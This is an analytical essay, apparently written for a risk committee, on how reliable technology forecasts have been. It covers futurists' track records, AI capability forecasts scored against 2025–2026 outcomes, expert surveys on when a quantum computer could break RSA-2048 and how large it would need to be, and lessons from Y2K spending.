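Two people who reviewed much the same evidence reached opposite conclusions about whether this record is good enough to act on. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can foresee such things. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky had the firm Arb Research collect predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their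 fiction rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

Of the predictions that Arb could settle, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Of those that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers these casual guesses by novelists and thinks getting about half right is respectable.

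The programmer Dan Luu took futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, graded their predictions exactly as written, and found that 7% of Ray Kurzweil's were correct, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Kurzweil's admirers had cited the same set of his predictions as evidence that he was right 86% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of forecasters, and more comes from the grading. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky leaves the last group out of the percentages, while Luu would drop the ambiguous ones and count near misses as misses. If every prediction in that group were a miss, Asimov would fall from 44% to 35% and Clarke from 47% to 40%, both still far above 7%. Luu also wouldn't grade some passages that Arb marked correct, such as one saying the computer "may well" be used to foster human creativity.

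The number of Kurzweil's predictions that count as true depends on how the ratings are combined. In 1999 he made 105 predictions for 2019, and volunteers on the forum LessWrong later rated each from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu averages the ratings, rounds to the nearest grade, and finds three true predictions. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the same forum, counts six as true if the median rating must be 1, eight if the average must be below 2, and fourteen if the most common rating must be 1. Three is probably too harsh, because under the strictest rule a single dissenting rater can keep a prediction from counting as true. But even fourteen is only 13% of the predictions, so Kurzweil's record is poor under all of these methods.

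Karnofsky asks whether a thoughtful person can say something unobvious about the distant future with a decent chance of being right, and Asimov's record suggests that one can. Luu asks whose methods deserve trust, and concludes that people with one big idea and a shallow grasp of the subject do badly. A 45% hit rate on surprising claims is ample reason for a committee to spend a little money investigating a risk, but a very poor basis for writing a single date into a ten-year budget.

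Luu does name some people who predicted well, including the engineer Steve Yegge, who was right about 50% of the time, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. He credits their deep knowledge of their own field. But he admits that he chose them from memory, already knowing they had been right, so this is weak evidence that expertise helps.

His account of Kurzweil is more useful because it qualifies the finding that trend forecasts do best. Kurzweil also forecast from trends, and in 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where much of it came from poorer countries catching up. A committee that receives a trend forecast should ask to see the data, and should ask someone who works in the field what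 is driving the trend and what would stop it.

### Too early or too late?

Mullins reports that long-term forecasts were equally likely to predict an event too early or too late, which would mean a committee can't correct them by simply adding a few years. But the calculation covers only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample. Some of the others predicted events that still hadn't happened, so their errors couldn't be measured. Including them would shift the balance toward predictions that were too early.

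Most famous failed forecasts also expected technologies too early. In 1960 Clarke imagined that, perhaps before the end of the century, huge factories would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater. No company sells fusion power yet. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by about 2010, and later by 2019. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but most cars still need a driver.

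Recent forecasts of clean energy were also too optimistic. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

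On AI, the same superforecasters were wrong in the other direction. They gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. The Brier scores for that question are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, where 1 is the worst possible score. Across the Olympiad question and three standard tests of AI models, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists gave 24.6%.

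The same group of forecasters was too optimistic on some questions and too cautious on others within one tournament, so a general leaning either way does not explain the errors. The explanation in Albright's study is likelier. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines have to be built one at a time, while AI had been improving along with computing power and spending for a decade, and the superforecasters doubted that this would continue. One cause, faster progress than expected, would produce all four AI results, so they are not four separate surprises.

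Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The questions suited these rules, since many concerned slow-moving figures or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

### AI timelines against late 2026

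The largest surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a median answer of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, still got a median of 2060 in 2022, so nearly all of the change came between the last two surveys. ChatGPT was released in that interval. The review leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or were just following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

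Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, so forecasts of earlier milestones are more informative. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2028 an AI system could independently build a website that processes payments from scratch. By June 2026, METR had seen agents complete some tasks that take people weeks. The forecast date was therefore too late, but only by a year or two.

The gap is wider in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed 277 experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60%. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann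 hypothesis, one of the seven problems, produced with AI. This was about fourteen months after the survey closed and fourteen years before 2040.

A forecaster who gives 60% odds to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. If the question only asks whether the event will happen by a distant deadline, the score doesn't penalize a forecaster who expected it in 2038 when it came in 2026. A committee that commissions forecasts should ask for odds at several dates, say two, five, ten and twenty years out, because otherwise it won't find out until very late that its experts expect events later than they occur.

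LEAP has also asked about AI's performance on a hard programming test. The median forecasts were low, although the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% accuracy by 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. LEAP has an advantage over a one-off survey because it returns to the same people. In 2026 it repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. Once enough questions resolve, readers will be able to see which experts changed their minds for good reasons.

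The most recent general scoring is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has published AI forecasts. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Almost the only people who were too optimistic were the leaders of AI companies, and not by much. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. His own projections for the end of 2026, from a March 2025 article that critics had called hype, were also too slow.

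Some forecasts did predict developments too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Two of its writers graded its measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a development the scenario placed 18 months ahead would take 24 months. People grading their own work have an incentive to be lenient, but these two published a result unfavorable to their own scenario. Few forecasters in this literature have made predictions that are as easy to check.

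### Abilities, uses and harms

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, seems to contradict Todd. The site collects the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

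Five predictions are too few for a meaningful percentage, and the sample is skewed toward rash claims because the site looks for bold ones. The one correct prediction was about what AI can do, while three of the four misses were about how widely people would use it. Software could read many kinds of scan well years ago, yet hospitals still employ radiologists, who also talk to doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes. The prediction about code may turn out to be early rather than wrong, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

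Researchers make the same distinction about their own field. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. The two questions overlap so heavily that some of the 69-year gap must come from the wording, so relying on one question is risky. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post on LessWrong, reaches a similar view from history. It reports an impression that past futurists judged fairly well what would be feasible, were often too optimistic about when, and had little ability to foresee the social consequences.

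The retrospective studies also mostly assess only whether a technology was feasible. Kott and Perconti deliberately scored whether a working system existed and ignored how many armies had bought it, since purchases depend on wars and politics. That makes scoring cleaner, but a risk committee needs to know when somebody will use the technology in a way that harms the institution, and there is hardly any record of such forecasts.

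The best-known forecast of harm was wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and in a later edition he extended the period to the 1980s, as Luu recounts. One failure proves little about forecasts of other harms, but the 2022 tournament provides more systematic evidence. Accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about catastrophe by 2100, so a committee can't identify the people to trust on distant disasters by seeing who did best on near ones. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

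The delay between a technology gaining an ability and causing harm depends on who has to act. Thousands of hospitals, insurers and regulators have to change what they do before AI displaces radiologists, so knowing when AI will be able to do the job doesn't help much in predicting when that will happen. An attack, however, needs only one capable attacker. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so it required no customers. For such threats, including codebreaking by a hostile state, the committee should use the forecast date of the ability as its estimate of when harm could start, without adding the years that ordinary products take to spread.

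None of these studies counts the technologies that arrived without being forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, because a country that fails to anticipate a weapon can suffer as much as one that prepares for the wrong weapon. The share of forecasts that came true therefore overstates how well the forecasts would have protected anyone.

### How wide a margin to allow

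For a technology expected in 15 years, the 30% rule gives a window of about 10.5 to 19.5 years. Only about three in eight technology forecasts in the Bryce study landed inside such a window. Among events that did happen, the average miss was five to seven years for most methods and ten for expert opinion, and the worst misses exceeded twenty years. A committee should therefore allow at least about seven years either way on a 15-year forecast.

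A forecast has to allow for the technology never arriving. About a quarter of the military forecasts for 2020, and more than half of Kahn and Wiener's list, had not come true by the forecast date. Some of those technologies will arrive later and some never will. The committee should be wary of anyone who gives a single year, and even more wary of anyone who claims 90% confidence.

Forecasts of AI's abilities over the next few years need an uneven margin of error. Outside panels have mostly predicted dates that were too late, so the committee should treat their median date as closer to the end of the likely range than to its middle. For a company leader's promise, Todd's rule is to multiply the stated period by one to three, so "within a year" would mean one to three years. The rule describes 18 unusually fast months and may not hold for the next 18. It is still a better starting point for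 a tripwire than dismissing company leaders as salespeople, which would have been a serious mistake since 2025.

Whether a seven-year error matters depends on the decision. The hospital group assumed even odds of a codebreaking machine in 14.8 years. Suppose the true figure is seven years later, with the curve stretched to fit. A file sent today then has about a 29% chance of exposure instead of 51%. The expected loss is still about $2.6 million a year, so the $3 million switch pays for itself in about 14 months. If the machine comes seven years sooner, delay on the bookings costs at most about $122,000 a year, still less than the $150,000 that the group earns by waiting, so neither decision changes. An eight-year error in that direction would raise the cost of delay to about $158,000, and the group should then switch the bookings too.

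## How have forecasts of the quantum threat fared?

Most old technology forecasts lack either a clear date or a probability, but Mosca's forecast of the quantum threat has both. The 2015 note that set out Mosca's inequality gave a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

Nobody has announced a break of RSA-2048. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Cryptographically Relevant Quantum Computer (CRQC)* (2026) reports that no existing machine can do it and that the largest quantum computers are many generations short of one that could. The AI companies that found weaknesses in current cryptography named no algorithms, so they haven't claimed a break of RSA-2048. If nobody breaks it by New Year, the outcome counts as 0, and the forecast's probability of one-seventh earns a Brier score of one-seventh squared, or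 about 0.02, where 0 is perfect.

### Why a good score proves so little

Forecasters who thought the threat was remote will have scored even better. One who gave it a 1% chance gets 0.0001. The gap between 0.02 and 0.0001 is weak evidence about which forecaster to believe, even though the ratio is large.

If a committee had trusted Mosca and the 1% forecaster equally in 2015, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, would now move it from 50–50 to 54–46 in favor of the 1% forecaster. The shift is small because both thought it likely that no machine would arrive. Mosca gave that outcome an 86% chance, and the 1% forecaster gave it 99%. It would take about 16 independent results like this one to make the 1% forecaster ten times as credible as Mosca. If a machine had arrived, the same rule would have moved the committee to about 93–7 in Mosca's favor.

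The forecast for 2031 will be even less informative, because a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. But a committee can already compare it with newer estimates. If the machine has not come by the end of 2026, Mosca's two figures imply a 42% chance that it will come in the following five years. Animesh Shaw's cost-of-delay model draws curves through the 2025 expert survey, and these give about 11 to 26% for the same period. So anyone who still quotes the even chance by 2031 is giving much higher odds than the experts Mosca surveys.

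All of this assumes that no government secretly has a codebreaking machine already. If one does, the correct score for Mosca's forecast is 0.73, which is very poor, but outsiders will keep recording it as 0.02. The state of public hardware makes a secret machine unlikely in 2026, but outsiders can't rule one out.

### What the experts answer each year

Since 2019 Mosca and Marco Piani have run an annual survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risk in the financial industry. The main question has stayed the same. Experts estimate the chance that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours will exist within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

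Each expert picks one of seven bands for each period. The table shows the values that Mosca and Piani give each band when they calculate their low and high averages. The last column shows how the 32 experts in the 2024 survey answered for the ten-year period.

| Answer | Low reading | High reading | Experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 1% | 5% | 11 |
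| Unlikely | 5% | 30% | 7 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely | 99% | 100% | 0 |

The 2024 answers for ten years average 19% on the low reading and 34% on the high one. The low reading rose by about half in a year, to 28%. Ivezic gives the 2024 low reading as 14%, which would mean it doubled, but 14% is the same survey's high reading for five years.

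The average doesn't show how much the 2024 panel disagreed. Nearly half of the experts put the chance below 5%, while the five most confident account for 44% of the high reading. One respondent called the odds within ten years "near-zero" but thought progress could speed up very suddenly at some point.

In this series of surveys since 2022, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) supplies the first row and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) the second. The last column gives the number of years from the survey date until the estimate reaches 50%, found by linear interpolation between the survey horizons on either side.

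| Survey | Experts | Ten years, low | Ten years, high | Fifteen years, low | Low reading passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10% | 27% | 31% | About 2040 |
| 2023 | 37 | 17% | 31% | 33% | About 2042 |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% | 34% | 39% | About 2042 |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% | 49% | 51% | About 2040 |

### Is the 2025 jump real?

The high reading rose 15 points in 2025, after rising three or four points a year before that. Ivezic warns that with 26 experts and such wide bands, two or three people changing their answers can produce a headline. Mosca and Piani themselves note that an expert who thinks the chance is 25 to 35% could reasonably pick either "unlikely" or the middle band, and could switch from one survey to the next without changing their mind.

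This appears to explain only part of the rise. When one of 26 experts moves from "unlikely" to the middle band, the high reading rises by about 1.5 points. Three such moves would add less than five points, and a 15-point rise would take about ten.

The panel has also lost members every year since 2021, when the Global Risk Institute reported the opinions of 47 experts. If the skeptics had left and the optimists had stayed, the average would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. But removing the six most skeptical answers from the 2024 survey, which leaves 26, gives a ten-year average of only 23% on the low reading and 42% on the high one, compared with 28% and 49% in 2025. Newcomers who were more optimistic than the people they replaced could explain the rest of the rise, but a real change of opinion seems the likelier cause.

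The panel's median estimate of the ten-year chance rose from about 5% in 2022 to about 30% in 2025. In 2022, exactly half of the experts put the chance above 5%. In 2025, according to Ivezic, exactly half put it at about even or higher, which in the survey's bands means at least 30%. The median is a better guide than the average because a few extreme answers can't move it far.

### Who is answering

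Mosca's company, evolutionQ, carries out the survey and also sells quantum-safe security products, as the 2024 report discloses. The company does better if its customers expect the machine soon, which is a reason to check the work. The 2024 report gives the number of experts who chose each band, so anyone can recalculate the averages, as above. The choice of experts is harder to check.

John Mattsson, a specialist in cryptographic protocols, objects to that choice in particular because the survey asks people who build quantum computers whether the machines will work, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own field. He compares them with fusion researchers, who could have given equally confident answers in 1930. According to the 2024 report, more of its academic respondents now also have roles in companies, which strengthens the objection. The 2025 panel also had no member based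 in China, although the experts consider China the country most likely to challenge North America's lead.

Bernstein, replying to Mattsson in 2023, pointed to a bias in the other direction, since large-scale attackers who are recording encrypted traffic have a strong incentive to persuade everyone else to delay. That is a good reason to distrust an intelligence agency's reassurance, but it doesn't make the panel's dates more reliable.

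### The windows that have closed

The five-year forecasts from the 2019 and 2020 surveys have expired, and those from 2021 expire at the end of 2026. No quantum computer of the kind they forecast has appeared. The 2024 report gives a high estimate of 14% for five years and calls it the highest in the series so far, so none of the three earlier surveys can have exceeded it. Their Brier scores are therefore 0.02 at worst.

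Always answering "zero" would have scored better than all of these forecasts. The three windows also overlap, so they amount to little more than one result. The 2022 survey, which gave 6% on the high reading for the years to 2027, will probably also score well, but a committee will learn very little from that.

The first informative test comes in 2029. In 2024, 18 of the 32 experts put the chance of a machine within five years at less than 1%, and one put it above 70%. That one expert will score at least 0.49 if there is no machine by the end of 2029, and each of the 18 will score 0.98 or worse if there is one. The first ten-year forecasts, from the 2019 survey, can also be scored in 2029.

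Security professionals have been more alarmed than quantum researchers. Inside Quantum Technology's *73% of Cybersecurity Professionals Expect Quantum Computing to Crack Today’s Encryption* describes a survey of 305 senior security staff, 73% of whom expected quantum computers to break current encryption within five years. The article puts the expert consensus at ten years or more. A risk committee that relies on its own security team for a date should find out where the team got it.

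Smaller predictions have already come true or failed, and they are more useful than the five-year scores. In the 2022 survey, a respondent expected several technologies to demonstrate, within five years, error correction that makes a quantum memory more reliable. The Global Risk Institute's full report on the 2023 survey quotes the physicist Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, who thought the field was slightly behind schedule because nobody had reached "break-even", the point where an error-corrected qubit does no worse than the physical qubits it consists of. Another respondent that year thought superconducting technology would hit a roadblock "very soon". Google's superconducting Willow chip then went well past break-even, and Ivezic reports that other kinds of hardware have passed it too. The optimists were right about this milestone, which took less than five years to reach.

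Experts asked in 2022 what would convince them that a codebreaking quantum computer is feasible named milestones of very different difficulty. Alexandre Blais named a single error-corrected qubit that breaks even. Tracy Northup wanted repeated error correction during operations on 10 to 100 such qubits. Northup's milestone is closer to what codebreaking requires, so it would be the better trigger for a committee that wants a warning.

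Forecasts of the defense, post-quantum cryptography, have been fairly accurate. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) predicted standards within five years, and NIST published them in a little over four. *Crypto, Quantum, Post-Quantum*, a set of slides by the Swiss cryptographer Aumasson, predicted that a standard would take at least ten years from the NSA's announcement of its plans in August 2015, but it took nine. A standards body works to a published timetable, which makes its output much easier to predict than a breakthrough in physics.

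### Forty years, a hundred years, or 2032

Forecasts outside the surveys vary widely. In August 2015 the security writer Bruce Schneier expected a practical quantum computer in 30 to 40 years and not much sooner. He soon added a note to *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* withdrawing the estimate, because the NSA was acting as if the machine would come long before then and he deferred to its expertise.

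The NSA's behavior doesn't clearly justify the withdrawal. As a reader pointed out under the post, choosing new standards takes years and governments keep documents secret for decades, so the NSA would have had to start in 2015 even if it agreed with Schneier's date. As in Mosca's inequality, an institution's early preparation shows that it has long-lived secrets or slow systems, and may show nothing about when it expects the machine. Committees should be careful about counting another body's deadline as an independent forecast, particularly if that body set the deadline after reading the same expert survey.

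In his slides, Aumasson writes "not before 100 years" and adds that others say less than ten. He treats the question as one of insurance and asks the audience how much it would pay. So someone who expects no machine this century can still accept the harvesting argument if the premium is low.

Bernstein made one of the most specific forecasts in slides from 2023, and Bernstein (2026) repeated it in April. It gives a 50% chance that somebody will secretly have a quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that somebody will do so publicly by 2032. Most forecasts leave out this delay between a secret break and a public one. Because the first estimate concerns a secret machine, nobody may ever be able to check it, although it is the one that matters to an institution with secrets.

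In 2020, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel tried to base a forecast on data instead of opinion. They collected data on the quantum computers that laboratories had built since 2003 and combined each machine's number of qubits and error rate into one index. The index estimates how many error-free, or "logical", qubits a machine could imitate. It can fall below one because the machines of the time couldn't imitate even one. They then extended the trend for superconducting machines until the index reached 4,100, their estimate of what breaking RSA-2048 requires. Under their model, the chance of reaching that level before 2039 was less than 5%.

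Sevilla and Riedel assumed that qubit numbers and error rates would both keep improving exponentially. This favored quantum computing, since builders often have to sacrifice one for the other. But the model also ignored advances in algorithms, which Bernstein calls a common mistake. The omission mattered because by 2025, Ivezic reports, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher had cut the number of logical qubits needed for RSA-2048 to 1,730. Sevilla and Riedel offered their result as a supplement to expert opinion, not a complete forecast. Sevilla's own estimate, which allowed for surprises, was at most about 10% by 2040.

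The 2025 panel's answers imply a chance of about 42 to 62% that a code-breaking quantum computer will exist by the end of 2038, roughly ten times what the trend model gave. This is one of the few disagreements in the field that will be clearly settled by a set date. If such a machine exists by then, the model's Brier score, on which lower is better, will be at least 0.90. If not, the panel's will be between 0.18 and 0.38.

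### The bet

In April 2023, *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?* (Mattsson, 2023) offered a bet at even stakes on NIST's mailing list for post-quantum cryptography. Bernstein accepted the same day. So did John Sahhar, another cryptographer, who also offered to bet $1 million that a quantum computer would break a 256-bit elliptic curve by the end of 2050. Daniel Apon accepted too, suggested putting the money in escrow, and asked whether Mattsson would adjust it for inflation.

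A bet at even stakes shows only which side of 50% each person is on, so Mattsson's reasons are more informative. Mattsson argued that ordinary computers had paying customers from the start, and sales of each generation financed the next. Quantum computers have no such customers yet, and with interest rates rising, Mattsson expected investors to leave and the industry to shrink drastically before it could build a large machine. For evidence, Mattsson preferred a 2019 study in which the U.S. National Academies called a codebreaking machine within a decade highly unexpected. Bernstein preferred the Global Risk Institute's survey because it puts numbers on the risk and documents its method.

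There is now some evidence on part of Mattsson's forecast. Investment in quantum start-ups slowed in 2023, according to a report by the consulting firm McKinsey cited in Mosca and Piani's summary of the 2024 survey, but public funding held up. The industry did not collapse in the three years after the bet, and it produced Willow and several designs for a codebreaking machine that need far fewer resources. The forecast could still prove right, because a long project can lose its funding at any time. Several experts in the 2023 survey also said that a loss of money or interest could stop a machine from being built even if it is physically possible.

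Forecasts from the past year cluster between ten and twenty years. According to Ivezic, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, estimates about 15 years, or possibly ten if newer error-correction methods work. Bill Coish, a physicist on the 2025 panel, reviewed the main kinds of hardware, found that the remaining obstacles were mostly engineering problems, and expected somebody to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

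### How large a machine?

Researchers keep finding ways that a smaller quantum computer could break RSA-2048. Published estimates of the physical qubits needed have fallen by a factor of about 100,000 since 2012, but the reductions are not all of the same kind.

| Year | Physical qubits | What changed from the estimate before |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1 billion | Starting point, running for about a day |
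| 2019 | 20 million | Same assumed hardware, eight hours |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Same assumed hardware, up to a week |
| 2026, Pinnacle Architecture | Under 100,000 | A different kind of error correction |
| 2026, Oratomic and Caltech | About 10,000 | A different kind of qubit |

The 2012 and 2019 estimates give the clearest comparison. According to Google, they rest on the same hardware assumptions, and the later design is smaller and faster. The total work, measured roughly by multiplying qubits by hours, fell from about 24 billion qubit-hours to 160 million, a 150-fold reduction.

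The step from 2019 to 2025, by the Google researcher Craig Gidney, was more of a trade between qubits and time. The 2025 design needs a twentieth of the qubits but takes up to 21 times as long. A million qubits running for a week amount to at most 168 million qubit-hours, about the same as the 2019 design. This is still an advance, because a small machine is much easier to build than a large one, and an intelligence agency may not mind waiting a week. But the experts' survey is about a machine that finishes within 24 hours. If qubits and hours traded evenly, such a machine would need nearly 7 million qubits under either design, so the requirement would hardly have fallen.

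An old estimate can look new if its running time is left out. In slides from about a decade ago, Aumasson already cited an estimate of a million qubits to break RSA-2048, with a running time of months.

The 2026 estimates depend on new hardware as well as new mathematics. The size of the machine is roughly the number of logical qubits the algorithm needs, multiplied by the number of physical qubits that protect each one. For example, Chevignard's 1,730 logical qubits would require 865,000 physical qubits at 500 each, or 86,500 at 50 each. Older designs use the surface code, an error-correction method in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbors on a flat grid, as on Google's chips. The Pinnacle Architecture uses LDPC codes, which need far fewer physical qubits but require connections between qubits that may be far apart.

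One of the main disagreements in the field is whether engineers can build those connections. Stephanie Simmons, a physicist and an executive at a quantum company, said in the 2023 survey that LDPC codes were so much better that everyone should be designing for them. Dave Bacon of Google thought they still posed too many challenges for the hardware. Ivezic welcomes the Pinnacle result but says it depends on aggressive assumptions.

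The Oratomic and Caltech design uses neutral atoms, which researchers hold in place with light and can move around, making long-range connections easier. But atoms perform operations much more slowly than superconducting chips, so a count of 10,000 atoms isn't directly comparable to a count of a million superconducting qubits. Nobody has built the machine, although Ivezic calls the work a demonstration.

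The machines of 2025 had 100 to 1,000 qubits. They fell short of Gidney's requirement by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, of the Pinnacle figure by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and of the neutral-atom figure by a factor of 10 to 100. Engineers could plausibly close the last gap within an ordinary planning period, but only if the slow running time and the unproven connections turn out not to matter.

Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA-2048. Chevignard and colleagues followed their RSA result with one on elliptic curves in 2026, and Google also published new estimates. David Shaw, an analyst at the consultancy GQI who did not write the cost-of-delay model, cites results from Google, Oratomic and the quantum company Alice & Bob as the reason to stop using RSA-2048 as the benchmark. If the usable size of quantum computers doubled every two years,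 a rate invented for illustration, they would reach a target half as large two years sooner. An institution whose connections rely on elliptic curves should therefore assume an earlier date than any forecast for RSA-2048.

Ivezic would replace the annual survey with a running measure of what machines can do, such as how many logical qubits they have and how many operations those can perform. This would be more up to date, since several of the 2026 designs appeared after the 2025 panel had answered. Ivezic sells quantum consulting and promotes a tracking tool of this kind. Forecasting a date from present ability still requires a growth rate, and Sevilla and Riedel's model shows how quickly such a date can become outdated when estimates of the machine needed to break encryption change.

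### Closer, or only later?

Since 2022 the panel's expected date has hardly changed. On the low reading, the year by which a machine is as likely as not to exist went from about 2040 to 2042 and back to 2040. The estimated time remaining fell by 3.6 years, from 18.4 to 14.8, but three of those years passed between the surveys.

In the first survey, in 2019, half of the experts thought a machine likely, meaning a chance above 70%, by about 2035. In 2025 only six of 26 thought so, and half of the panel thought it likely only by about 2039. The expected date therefore moved back about four years in six, leaving the machine only about two years closer. Mosca and Piani describe the timeline as accelerating, which is true compared with 2023 and 2024 but not with 2019. According to Ivezic, they attribute the earlier dip to the pandemic, which tightened investment and interrupted some research. Mosca's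 own even odds for 2031 are earlier than either reading of the 2025 survey, which put even odds at about 2035 and 2040.

Some of the slippage comes from repeating the same odds each year. One respondent to the 2023 survey said they had deliberately given roughly the same odds every year since 2019, which pushes the date back a year each time. That is defensible for someone who thinks progress depends on a breakthrough that could come in any year. But if many experts answered that way, the panel would always place the machine about fifteen years ahead, and readers could learn little about progress from its dates.

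Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated size of the smallest quantum computer that could break the encryption fell by a factor of twenty, though the smaller machine might need longer than the 24 hours the survey specifies. The experts' expected date still moved later. They may have assumed from the start that the algorithms would improve, so their earlier dates already allowed for it. They may also have found the hardware harder to develop than they expected. The survey would be more useful if it asked them to separate these two effects.

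A committee can choose planning dates without resolving this. On present evidence, the chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 exists reaches 50% between 2035 and 2040, and is perhaps 25% or less by the end of 2031. Elliptic curves may be broken a few years earlier. The next survey will be the first whose experts have all had the chance to see designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits. If they still expect the chance to reach 50% near 2040, either they had already allowed for such advances or they doubt that anyone can build the designs. A committee should ask which before it treats the forecast as reassuring.

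## What has early preparation cost, and what has it achieved?

An institution that prepares early often can't tell afterward whether it needed to. If nothing goes wrong, the preparation may have worked, or the threat may have been small all along. Researchers have had decades to separate these explanations for two older programs, the repair of computers before the year 2000 and the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu.

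### The year 2000 and the 1976 vaccine

Many older programs stored a year as two digits. In 2000, a pension program that subtracted a birth year of 35 from a current year of 00 would get an age of minus 35. People knew the date of this threat, unlike that of a codebreaking quantum computer (CRQC), but they didn't know how many programs would fail or how much harm the failures would do.

In November 1999, the US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem from 1995 to 2001. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion. Gartner estimated worldwide spending at $300 billion to $600 billion. There were few serious failures on January 1, 2000.

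The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that institutions had wasted much of the money they spent preparing for the Y2K bug. Italy, South Korea and other countries that started late and spent far less did about as well as the United States and Australia, and so did many small firms that had prepared very little. Quiggin thought most organizations would have done better to wait and repair whatever broke.

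The comparison is a little unfair to the heavy spenders, because late starters benefited from their work. An Italian bank that did nothing until 1999 could install software its suppliers had already repaired for American customers, and could learn from those customers which systems were likely to fail. A missed fault could also do real harm. In the first months of 2000, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, sent wrong results from Down's syndrome screening to more than 150 pregnant women because its software had miscalculated their ages. But if the danger had been as widespread as the largest budgets implied, there should have been many more such cases. Quiggin is probably right that repairs to minor systems could have waited.

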